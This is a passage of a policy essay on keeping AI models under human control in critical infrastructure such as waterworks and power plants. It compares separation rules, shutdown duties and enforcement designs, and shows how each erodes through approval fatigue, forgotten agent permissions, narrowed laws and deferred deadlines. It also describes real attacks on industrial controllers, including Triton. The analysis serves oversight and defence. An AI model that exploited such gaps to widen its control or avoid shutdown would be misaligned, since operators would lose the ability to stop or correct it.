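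Jeffries and colleagues recommend further layers of protection that an attacker can't reprogram, such as pressure relief valves and walls that contain spills. These would protect equally well against an AI model's mistakes.

### What the agencies advised in December 2025

CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI in the United States issued the guidance with agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It distinguishes predictive machine learning, which plants typically use at levels 0 to 3, from language models, which they typically use at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

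The firmest advice from CISA and its partners is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also prefer that plants push data out. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and an audited staging area.

This advice leaves more room for AI control than it may seem to. The sentence about levels 4 and 5 describes what plants usually do and doesn't forbid anything else. The sentence about safety covers only physical safety, so a waterworks could argue that it doesn't apply to a model choosing pump speeds to save electricity, even though the wrong speed can burst a main. The agencies also advise operators to "limit" AI's active control without a human in the loop, not to rule it out. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance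 paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of the AI security company Noma Security, reads the guidance as treating AI as an adviser and not a controller. Her reading is a reasonable summary of the guidance's spirit but is stricter than its wording.

The agencies also tell operators to demand that vendors explain how their products use AI, let the operator switch AI features off, and say whether the products can work without a continuous internet connection. Kelley reports that many security chiefs find vendors quietly adding AI features to existing software. Without the agencies' terms, a plant could therefore acquire an AI model through an update. The agencies recommend that logs identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that an operator can tell who or what changed a setting, which is impossible when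 an agent uses an employee's login.

According to its disclaimer, the document does not "impose requirements" and all actions under it are voluntary. Operators' legal duties come from laws such as Montana's statute on AI in critical infrastructure and the EU AI Act. NSA (2025) summarized one of the main recommendations as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, but each operator judges that for itself.

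### How one plant could drift

A hypothetical waterworks starts with the arrangement that the agencies prefer. Once an hour, the data historian at level 3 sends a file of pump readings to the office network, where a language model looks for pumps that use too much electricity. Nothing on the office network can open a connection to the plant.

The model's readings can be an hour old, so an engineer lets it query the historian directly. The login is read-only, so the model still can't change anything. But its queries have to enter the plant's network, so the firewall between levels 3 and 4 now accepts connections from the office. An attacker who takes over the model's computer has a path through that boundary to level 3 and can search from there for weaknesses in the equipment below.

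**Suggested settings.** The model finds real savings, and operators get tired of copying its suggestions out of emails, so the waterworks displays them on the SCADA screen with an "accept" button. The operator's click is now the only barrier between the model and the pumps. Level 2 is no longer independent, because the model's connection can write to the system that operators use to run the plant. Operators also see the model's argument for a suggestion on the same screen they would use to check it.

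The operators accept nearly every suggestion, so managers let the software automatically accept any that change a pump's speed by 5% or less. These changes then go straight from the model to the controllers at level 1, without a human decision at level 2. If the software measures the 5% from the current speed, ten increases in a row can take a pump from 1,000 to about 1,630 revolutions per minute. Measuring it from a fixed speed would prevent this.

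Only the safety system, the relief valves and any limits in the controllers still protect the waterworks. It broke no binding rule along the way, and it could say it still "limits" the AI's control. Its only evidence for the last step was the operators' acceptance rate, which may just reflect approval fatigue.

From 2016, neural networks from Google's subsidiary DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling systems in Google's data centers, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, DeepMind announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. The change was made partly because operators had found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%.

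Google's change was better supported than the waterworks', as it followed two years of experience with the recommendations. At Google, the plant's control system checked every instruction against limits the operators had set, and the operators could take over at any time. The AI was also predictive software for a single job, so its record is weak evidence of how a general-purpose language model would behave in the same position.

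### How plants lost their air gaps

Industrial networks have been through a similar change with the erosion of air gaps, which physically isolate a network by leaving it no cable or radio link to any other. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recall that utilities gradually began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think this pattern is now repeating with AI.

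The connections had practical benefits. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, notes that industrial controllers often sit in unstaffed pump houses, substations and remote well sites. A cellular modem lets an engineer manage such a site without driving there, and it may be the only connection available. Equipment makers have also made connecting easier. Umbelino describes controllers that have built-in web servers and can send data directly to cloud platforms.

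Censys found about 134,000 internet-connected hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. The United States had over 40,000. About 70% of the total were on consumer or mobile networks, where the registered owner of the address is often the phone company. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may therefore have no way to warn the utility that runs it.

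These counts depend heavily on the method. Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, found around 170,000 exposed addresses a month through most of 2025, using 13 industrial protocols. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* compares four recent counts of exposed Rockwell controllers and related hosts, which range from 1,610 to 4,148. The counts also include devices other than pump and valve controllers, such as building management systems.

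The trend is clearer than the total: exposure rose, then leveled off or, for some products, fell. SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the number of exposed industrial systems grew by roughly 30,000 in the three years after a 2021 count. Umbelino's figures then peaked in January 2025 and leveled off. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* found that exposure of four products that Iranian hackers had targeted or shown interest in fell by 2.8% to 30.9% between June 2025 and March 2026. Some owners may have disconnected equipment after warnings, but well over 100,000 systems are still exposed, decades after utilities started connecting equipment.

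Attackers took advantage of this in July 2026. They targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Censys says they changed controllers' passwords to lock operators out and altered network addresses to disconnect the devices. Some utilities issued boil-water notices and ran their plants by hand for extended periods. The FBI said in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that it had received reports of flooding and lost pressure.

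CISA (2026) urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible. It later counted more than 100 targeted systems in the water sector in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers most often got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem.

CISA warned that staff, vendors or contractors may have installed modems without documenting them, so a utility might believe its systems are still air-gapped when they are not. The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks at several victims, which could let an attacker reuse one method at many sites. A contractor that installs the same AI connector at 50 waterworks could create the same problem.

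### Triton and the key switch

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with the Triton malware. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which have a physical key switch on the front. A Schneider director told Dow Jones that an engineering workstation can reprogram the controllers when the switch is set to "program", according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* explains that the controller would not have accepted a new program in the "run" position.

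The key switch on the safety controller was a separation rule built into hardware. Nobody could change the safety program over the network unless someone first turned the key at the controller. But Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a finding by the security company Dragos that the switch was in program mode, which allows such changes, during the attack. The plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against best practice. In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, the safety engineer Mostia (2018) criticized the plant for using the same engineering terminals for the ordinary controls and the safety system.

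These lapses removed several protections that should have worked independently. Jeffries and colleagues report that the attackers spent at least a year on the corporate network before they reached the safety system through the operations network. They disguised their program as Schneider's own software for reading the safety system's logs. The program then exploited a previously unknown flaw to take control of the controllers' memory.

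A bug in the malware prevented a possible disaster. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), several safety controllers detected an anomaly and automatically put the plant into a safe state. Even so, the plant's support team didn't recognize a cyberattack at first, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

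Nobody has publicly established why staff left the key in the wrong position. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, six controllers were in program mode, a ten-minute walk from the control room. Its narrator guesses that the operators were lazy, but Rasmussen's account of drift could explain the lapse even if they were no lazier than most. Each change takes 40 minutes of walking, because someone has to go there and back to turn the key, then again to return it. At two changes a week, leaving the key in program mode saves about 70 hours of walking a year, and the plant works exactly as before until somebody attacks it.

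Limits on software access can erode in the same way. An engineer might give an AI coding agent permission to install new control programs for an afternoon and forget to revoke it. If the agent runs on a workstation that can also program the safety system, which is the plant's last automatic defense, the key switch may be all that prevents the agent from changing that system.

The FBI advises plants to audit the keys regularly, manage changes to their position, and display an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in program mode. An alarm makes a key left in program mode much harder to overlook, though people can get used to an alarm that is always on. The advice is still needed nearly a decade after Triton. In March, EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) told water utilities to keep their ordinary controllers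 in run mode too, so that nobody could modify them remotely.

### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, enforces separation without relying on anyone to turn a key. In a common design, a transmitter on the plant's side sends light down an optical fiber to a receiver on the office side. The receiver has no light source and the transmitter has no sensor, so nothing can travel back through the fiber, whatever software runs at either end.

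In an ordinary network connection, the sender waits for confirmation that each piece of data has arrived. Software on the plant's side therefore collects the data and gives the confirmations itself. Software on the office side rebuilds a copy of the historian, which can be only seconds out of date, and the AI model can query this copy as often as needed. The waterworks in the example could have fixed its problem with old readings this way, without opening a path into the plant.

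Engineers can't use the gateway to fix a fault from home, and vendors can't use it to install updates. Both are legitimate reasons to want a second connection, but a cellular modem behind the gateway would defeat its purpose. People can also carry software or data past the gateway. Jeffries and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that crossed air gaps on removable drives and damaged Iranian centrifuges. An operator who types in a model's suggestion also carries the model's output across, but at least has the chance to reject it first.

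US nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring these devices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires power plants to protect the digital systems that perform safety, security and emergency functions, but it doesn't prescribe a particular device. The commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable way to comply. It divides a plant's systems into levels and allows data to flow only outward from the two most protected ones. The guide numbers its levels in the opposite order from the Purdue model, so level 4 is the most protected. The guide isn't binding, but each plant's license requires it to follow an approved cybersecurity plan.

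A nuclear plant that wanted to give a language model a live link into its protected systems would have to deal with its regulator as well as its own engineers. Most water utilities have no comparable obligation. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway wherever another application needs data from a safety system, in any industry.

### What plants and robots use now

Much of the AI in industrial plants is older predictive software that forecasts electricity demand, finds leaks in water networks or warns that a generator is wearing out. Each program does a narrow job, and engineers can test it against past data. Some of these programs control equipment directly, as Google's cooling system does.

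Well-documented uses of language models have mostly stayed near the top of the Purdue model. In 2024, the utility PG&E announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would use generative AI to search the plant's technical documents. The software runs on computers at the site. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of a generative AI program that reads reports of planned and unplanned outages. A mistake in either system could mislead an engineer, but neither system can control the reactor or grid equipment.

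Language models have gone further in research, as in Joo and Kim's experiment on a working air-handling plant, and commercial plants may be following. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that manufacturers and electric grids, among others, are moving AI "from supporting roles into the control loop". He adds that some companies are exploring AI agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. Robert M. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, so the company benefits if operators worry about this shift. He gives no figures for how many plants have made it, and "exploring" may mean anything from a discussion to a trial on live equipment.

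Lee attributes the speed to boards, executives and investors pushing for AI, which puts pressure on testing schedules and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. This explanation also fits the incentives of firms in other fields.

AI models have been given control of robots faster than of other machinery, because a robot that can't act is of little use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its general-purpose Gemini model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Such models are called vision-language-action models. By September 2025, the company had split the work between two models. One plans the task and can search the web for information, and the other turns each step into motion.

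A robot like this doesn't have the Purdue model's levels between a general-purpose AI model and a motor. A ban on language models below level 4 would make little sense for it, since the model is there to move the motors. A firm rule can now only go in the robot's own controller, which can cap speed and force or stop the arm when a person comes close, whatever commands the model sends. Anthropic's November 2026 policy takes the same approach.

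Robots also bring general-purpose models into plants. If a waterworks bans language models from its control network but buys a robot to inspect its pump rooms, the robot may be able to physically turn a valve. The network rule would still be in force, and the firewalls would not record the action.

### The operators' case for AI

Operators have good reasons to want AI in their plants. CISA and its partners list lower costs, higher efficiency and better decisions among the possible benefits. In their fictional example, a generator maintenance system is meant to detect failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. A utility that met these targets would also have fewer breakdowns, which are dangerous.

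Staffing is another reason. Kelley writes that many power plants and water utilities are losing skilled workers to retirement. A small utility that can't replace an experienced operator may have to choose between an AI model's advice and no expert advice.

AI may also help to defend plants. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security community. The coalition argues that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target controllers faster than traditional defenses can respond, and it wants policymakers to support AI-enabled defenses in industrial systems. Strict separation would then make plants harder to defend if it kept out the defenders' AI while attackers used their own.

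Most of these benefits don't require a model to control anything. Predicting a breakdown, advising a new operator and spotting an intruder need only data from the plant, which a one-way gateway can supply. A model does have to send commands to the plant to make constant small adjustments, such as those that saved energy in Google's data centers, or to respond automatically to an attack that moves faster than people can. Even then, the operator could restrict the AI to the few settings or switches it needs. For example, a defensive agent might be able to disconnect the office network from the plant but not change a pump's speed.

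### When a plant can no longer go back

Pendleton and colleagues argue that once an operator gives a model control, taking it back gets harder with time. They expect AI to gradually replace human labor in critical infrastructure, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before changes to AI models and their integration into infrastructure make problems "difficult and prohibitively costly" to fix.

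Suppose a waterworks has 12 operators and gives an agent control of its pumps. In the first month, the plant would lose only the agent's savings by switching it off, because the operators can take over. Five years later, eight of them have left and the other four rarely run the pumps. If it takes a year to hire and train replacements, switching the agent off would leave the plant without enough people to run it. If managers then discovered a dangerous fault in the agent, they might keep using it because stopping would seem more dangerous.

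Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a power failure shuts down the data center that runs a grid's AI, the grid's operators may lose the tool they use to restore power. Running the model on site would help only if the site had its own backup power.

The AI provider could fail too. Lee asks what would happen if a market correction made an application unavailable overnight, and whether the plant could still run manually or on older systems. Utilities attacked in July 2026 needed this ability when they lost their controllers and had to operate by hand.

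The history of air gaps partly supports the argument about cost. Utilities that had built their work around remote access couldn't easily go back to sending someone to every pump house. But exposure of the products Censys studied fell, which suggests that some owners took equipment off the public internet or at least protected it better. So reversal is possible, especially when it means changing one connection rather than rebuilding a workforce.

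A plant can keep the option of running without an AI agent if it pays for it in advance. CISA and its partners note that keeping people involved in decisions preserves their training for emergencies. A waterworks could employ four more operators than it needs day to day and run the pumps without the agent for one shift a month. If the agent saves $2 million a year and the extra operators cost $400,000, the plant still saves $1.6 million. The monthly shift would also show whether the staff could still run the pumps, with the agent available to take over if they could not.

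## How laws that require separation are weakened

Spare operators and practice shifts cost money every year, so many plants will probably lose the ability to run without their AI unless a law makes them keep it. In January 2025, Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced a bill that would have required them to keep it, but the version the governor signed in April did not include that requirement.

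### Montana's shutdown duty

The main purpose of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was to limit regulation. The act declares a right to own and use computing technology, including AI, for lawful purposes. The state can restrict this right only with a narrowly tailored measure that serves a "compelling" interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this standard, called strict scrutiny, is the hardest test US courts apply to a law.

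The bill also imposed duties on operators of critical infrastructure, which in Montana law covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems. As introduced, it required any "deployer" (an organization using AI) whose AI controlled all or part of such a facility to:

- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time;
- consider what a full shutdown might disrupt;
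- review every year, and test, a policy with a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI.

A waterworks with four operators left, none of whom had run the pumps in years, would have failed an honest test of that plan. It would then have had to train more people or give its AI agent less to do.

The final text, which the Montana Legislature enrolled that spring, requires only that the deployer "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

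"After deploying" sets no deadline, and it lets the operator connect the AI before thinking about the risks. The deployer must develop a policy but doesn't have to follow, test or update it. It also has to *consider* a framework, which it can do and then reject the advice. (One of the standards named, "ISO/IEC 4200", seems to be a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. ISO 4200 is about steel tubes.)

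The last sentence of the AI duty in Montana's law accepts any "plan prepared under federal requirements" as compliance, even if the plan doesn't mention AI. Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to prepare emergency response plans. Read literally, Montana's law lets a waterworks comply with a plan it wrote before it had any AI. A court might read the sentence more narrowly, but the law names no agency to bring a case and sets no penalty.

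The amendment also made it harder for Montana to restore the shutdown duty by regulation. The original bill's examples of compelling interests included the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The final list includes only a requirement that such a facility develop a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a county that wanted private utilities to keep a manual fallback could still argue that public safety is a compelling interest, though it wouldn't have needed to under the original bill.

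### What the new definition leaves out

The original duties applied to any machine-learning system that controlled a facility, but the enacted duty applies only to "critical" AI, meaning AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define a consequential decision, but it excludes a long list of systems, such as spreadsheets, cybersecurity tools and AI that performs a narrow procedural task.

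One exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The only condition is that an acceptable use policy prohibits the technology from generating unlawful content. Most commercial language models have such a policy, but a ban on unlawful content does not prevent a model from running a pump at an unsafe speed.

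A chatbot that recommends pump speeds to a waterworks operator falls outside the law, even if the operator accepts every recommendation. It is less clear whether the law covers a language model agent that sets the speeds itself. The waterworks could argue that the agent's commands are "other content" and therefore excluded, but a court could rule that the exclusion is for systems that inform people, not ones that run machinery. The exclusion doesn't cover a small predictive controller that uses no language. The law may therefore treat the most general and least predictable type of AI more leniently than the simplest.

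Parts of the definition in Montana's law closely resemble Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, which has a similar exclusion for natural-language systems. Colorado's law defines "consequential decisions" as decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Montana's law uses the term without defining it, so courts would have to work out what it means for a pump or a power line.

### An amendment without an explanation

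Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested the amendment that weakened it, according to the text published by the Montana Legislature, which gives no reason for the change. According to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a Senate committee heard the bill on January 30 and approved the amended version 13–0 on February 25. The full Senate then passed it 50–0 and the House 61–38.

Zolnikov's comments to reporters during the session don't explain the change either. In the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, he said he wanted to "open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". Speaking about his earlier privacy law, he told Murphy (2025) that "the big power brokers don't have people on the ground here". If that was still true, industry lobbying is slightly less likely to be the cause, but his motive is unknown.

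The amendment narrowed the original bill's definition and also removed the duty to have a tested fallback plan. There was a reasonable case for a narrower definition, because the original covered any machine-learning system that controlled part of a facility, so a small plant with one automated valve would have needed a plan. But narrowing the definition would have solved that problem without removing the duty.

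A right to compute did not require the change either. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault support right-to-compute laws on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. They write that lawmakers can require "human override mechanisms" in sensitive settings without undermining the right.

The change was also easy to miss. Three days after the committee removed the fallback plan, the Daily Montanan still described the policy as something "to fall back on". LegiScan's title for the enacted law still includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

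### What other states copied

Legislators elsewhere have mostly worked from Montana's weaker version. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* even repeats the reference to "4200". The bill as reported by a House committee is still somewhat stricter than Montana's law. The policy must *conform* to a recognized framework and to federal rules, and the operator must adopt it before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards.

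The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act*, a bill introduced in January 2026, would require deployers to follow their policies, review them every year and certify that they comply. A missing or false certificate could cost up to $10,000. But the bill covers only AI that controls a facility "without contemporaneous human oversight", so a waterworks might avoid these requirements by having an operator click "approve" 1,200 times a day.

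Virginia's bill would also protect deployers that follow their policies from many claims for damage under state law, except in cases of injury, death or gross negligence. If an agent burst a water main and flooded a row of shops, the company that deployed it might pay the shopkeepers nothing. Companies that bear less of the loss have more reason to connect models to such systems, so this protection works against the rest of the bill.

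The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, removed the operator's duty from its model *Right to Compute Act*, which mentions a risk management policy only as an example of what a state may have a compelling interest in requiring. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) closely followed this model. It passed the state's House in March 2026 but went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

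| Text | Must the operator be able to switch the AI off? | What policy must the operator have? |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced | Yes | One with a fallback plan, reviewed yearly and tested |
| Montana, as enacted | No | One written after deployment |
| Ohio, as reported by committee | No | One that conforms to a recognized framework |
| Virginia, as introduced | No | One that the operator follows and reviews yearly |
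| ALEC model and New Hampshire bill | No | None |

Some legislators have proposed stronger rules under other names. A California bill, as summarized by LegiPlex, would require state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person approve an AI system's actions before they take effect, with some exceptions. In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would impose a shutdown requirement on developers of the most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

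### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes a duty much like the one Montana removed. The act treats AI as "high-risk" if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the provider (the company that supplies the AI) to design such AI so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override its output and to stop it in a safe state with a button or something similar. The act doesn't forbid such AI to control equipment, or require a person to approve each action.

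Providers must also manage risks, build in logging and document how the system works. The organization using the AI must have it overseen by people with the necessary training and authority. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It came into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The National Law Review (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected, though it warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause in AI regulation. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved by a year, to August 2, 2028.

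The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Both were real problems, and a company that built its system in 2026 without a standard might have had to rebuild it when the standard arrived.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the EU AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause that month, but in November the Commission proposed one. The late standards gave it a separate reason to do so, so the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay.

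More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of digital changes as a rollback of people's rights. The EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly. Another objection is that the standards would have made compliance easier but weren't necessary for it. A waterworks doesn't need a European standard to install a stop button or train someone to use it. The EU could have applied the oversight duties on time and postponed only the duties that depended on detailed technical tests.

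The final version also removed the possibility of an earlier start. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments Parliament adopted in March 2026, and the law that followed has fixed dates. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the duties will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

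### What the delay exempts

Some systems may never have to meet the postponed duties. The act generally exempts high-risk AI that is already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells one AI pump controller on December 1, 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The 16-month delay therefore gives companies more time to launch exempt products.

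The exemption is less useful for an agent built on a language model, because its developer may replace the model every few months and a new model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, and these should include many of the systems used by publicly run waterworks.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimization, efficiency, automation or convenience, no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

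Suppose a company sells an agent that sets pump speeds to save electricity. Although its purpose is optimization, the agent should still be high-risk because a bad setting could let the pressure drop until contaminated water entered the pipes. But its provider makes the first assessment and has a financial reason to find that a failure would only waste electricity. The exception also mentions health and safety but not property, so it may not cover an agent whose worst failure would flood empty basements. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and these could settle some of these cases.

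Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, which includes many industrial robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these are supposed to apply by August 2, 2028. If the Commission is late, as the standards bodies were, robots with AI safety components will still have to meet general machinery rules but not the ones written for AI.

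Lawmakers rejected at least one proposal to loosen the act. Providers can decide that a system on the act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register such systems in an EU database. The final law kept the registration requirement and only shortened the form, so regulators can still see who has claimed the exemption.

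### Glass-Steagall and the rising limit

US banking law shows how a separation rule can weaken over several decades. Congress passed the Banking Act of 1933 after thousands of banks failed. Four of its sections, known as the Glass-Steagall Act, separated banks that take deposits from firms that underwrite securities (buy new shares or bonds from the issuer to resell them). Congress wanted to keep depositors' money out of this riskier business.

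Section 20 barred many banks from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in underwriting and similar work. Congress didn't say how much counted as "principally". In April 1987, the Federal Reserve's board voted 3–2 to let three banking groups underwrite some of the restricted securities through subsidiaries. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, voted against. Each subsidiary could earn up to 5% of its revenue from this work, and the rest had to come from securities that banks could already handle, such as government bonds. The board raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and in December 1996 announced an increase to 25%.

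The increases were larger than the percentages suggest. If a subsidiary earned $95 million from government bonds, it could earn this much from restricted securities:

| Limit | Restricted revenue allowed | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $10.6 million | $105.6 million |
| 25% | $31.7 million | $126.7 million |

A fivefold increase in the limit allowed more than six times as much restricted business. A bank could raise the allowed amount further by moving more government bond trading into the subsidiary, because that increased the total used to calculate the limit.

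Securities firms challenged the Federal Reserve in court because the rule protected them from competition by banks. In 1988, an appeals court upheld the use of a revenue limit. Ten years later, the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that also owned a large securities firm. Existing law gave the merged company at least two years to sell the businesses that a banking group could not own, chiefly insurance. Before that period ended, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of November 1999 let banks, securities firms and insurers combine. It repealed section 20 and the related ban on shared directors and officers, but kept the limits on what a bank itself can underwrite.

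### Capture or adaptation

Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Banks lobbied for decades, the Federal Reserve gave them much of what they wanted without a vote in Congress, and Citicorp completed a merger that could stay intact only if the law changed. Some critics also blame the repeal for making banks larger and more willing to take risks before the 2008 financial crisis.

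Defenders of the repeal argue that the original rule rested on a mistake. Kroszner and Rajan's *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994) found that securities underwritten by banks' affiliates before 1933 defaulted less often than similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks. Defenders add that Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the most prominent failures of 2008, were investment banks that could have existed in the same form under the old rule. Citigroup, the product of the 1998 merger, needed a large government rescue, but many of its losses came from mortgage-related assets, some of which banks could already hold under Glass-Steagall.

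Both accounts are partly right. Banks clearly wanted the rule gone, but by 1996 the Federal Reserve had nine years of experience with the subsidiaries. That is much better evidence than Montana or the EU offered for their changes, so the increase to 25% looks more like justified relaxation than erosion.

The evidence for full repeal was weaker. The subsidiaries had operated under a revenue limit and behind "firewalls" that restricted their dealings with the bank, and the Federal Reserve had removed many of the firewalls only in 1997. Their record gave little indication of how a much larger securities business would perform without the limit.

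### Five legal routes

Lawmakers and regulators used five methods in these cases, each of which can leave the law's name and stated purpose unchanged.

| Route | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed definition | Montana's "critical" AI; the EU's "safety component" | Fewer systems are covered |
| Duty turned into paperwork | Montana's shutdown capability became a written policy | The operator can comply without being able to run the plant by hand |
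| Deferred date | The EU's high-risk duties moved to December 2027 | Systems launched in the meantime may stay exempt |
| Deemed compliance | Montana accepts a plan made under federal rules | An older document can satisfy the new duty |
| Raised threshold | The Federal Reserve's limit rose from 5% to 25% | More of the restricted activity becomes legal |

None of these methods is always harmful. The Omnibus also allows deemed compliance, under which a high-risk AI system can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That saves a company from proving the same thing twice, because that act has its own detailed requirements. Montana's version is worse because nothing ensures that the federal plan deals with the same risk. Virginia's bill would fix this by accepting a federal plan only if it addresses "substantially the same risks".

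Deferral is the easiest of the five to reverse, because the duty starts automatically unless lawmakers postpone it again. A narrowed definition, or a duty that exists only on paper, lasts until lawmakers pass another law. Raising a threshold may need only a regulator's decision, as it did at the Federal Reserve, and a regulator can lower it again. But by then companies may have built businesses that depend on the higher threshold and will fight to keep it.

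These methods can also be combined. Suppose a state has 100 plants where AI controls some equipment, and a law requires all of them to be able to switch it off. Legislators then adopt a definition that excludes 50 of the plants, accept existing federal plans from another 30, and let the last 20 comply by writing a policy. All 100 plants now comply, even though the law doesn't require any of them to be able to run without the AI.

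## Which enforcement designs resist circumvention

All 100 plants could comply with that weakened law because it left each operator to decide what compliance meant. Other designs leave less to the people who want the rule gone. Five tests help to predict how well a design will withstand companies, vendors and users:

1. Who can lift the rule, and do they profit from lifting it?
2. Does it fail closed, so that a missing, late or broken check means no access?
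3. Does it still work when the agent has a general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a code runner?
4. Can outsiders see a breach?
5. What does compliance cost?

Cost belongs on the list because a company will put far more effort into escaping a rule that costs it $2 million a year than one that costs it $20,000.

| Design | Who can lift it, and do they gain? | Fails closed? | Covers general-purpose tools? | Breach visible to outsiders? | Cost |
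|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The AI developer, which earns more from wider use | No | Yes, on paper | Rarely | Very low |
| Default-off setting | The user, who wants the feature | Only until someone turns it on | No, only the feature it controls | No | Very low |
| Human approval | The operator's employer, which saves staff time | Yes, if silence means refusal | Only if the software recognizes the action | No, since careless approvals look the same in a log | Grows with the number of requests |
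| Limited credential | The account's owner, often the company that wants the access | Yes, once it expires | Yes, if the agent can't get another login | Only through the target system's logs | Low |
| Limit held at the effector | The effector's owner: a bank gains little, a plant may gain a lot | Yes, if built that way | Yes | Often at a bank, rarely at a plant | Low |
| One-way hardware | The plant's owner, who has to rewire something | Yes | Yes | Yes, to an inspector on site | Loss of remote control and repair |
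| Licensing with inspection | A regulator, which earns nothing from it directly | Depends on what a missed deadline means | Yes, if the license covers effects | Yes | High |
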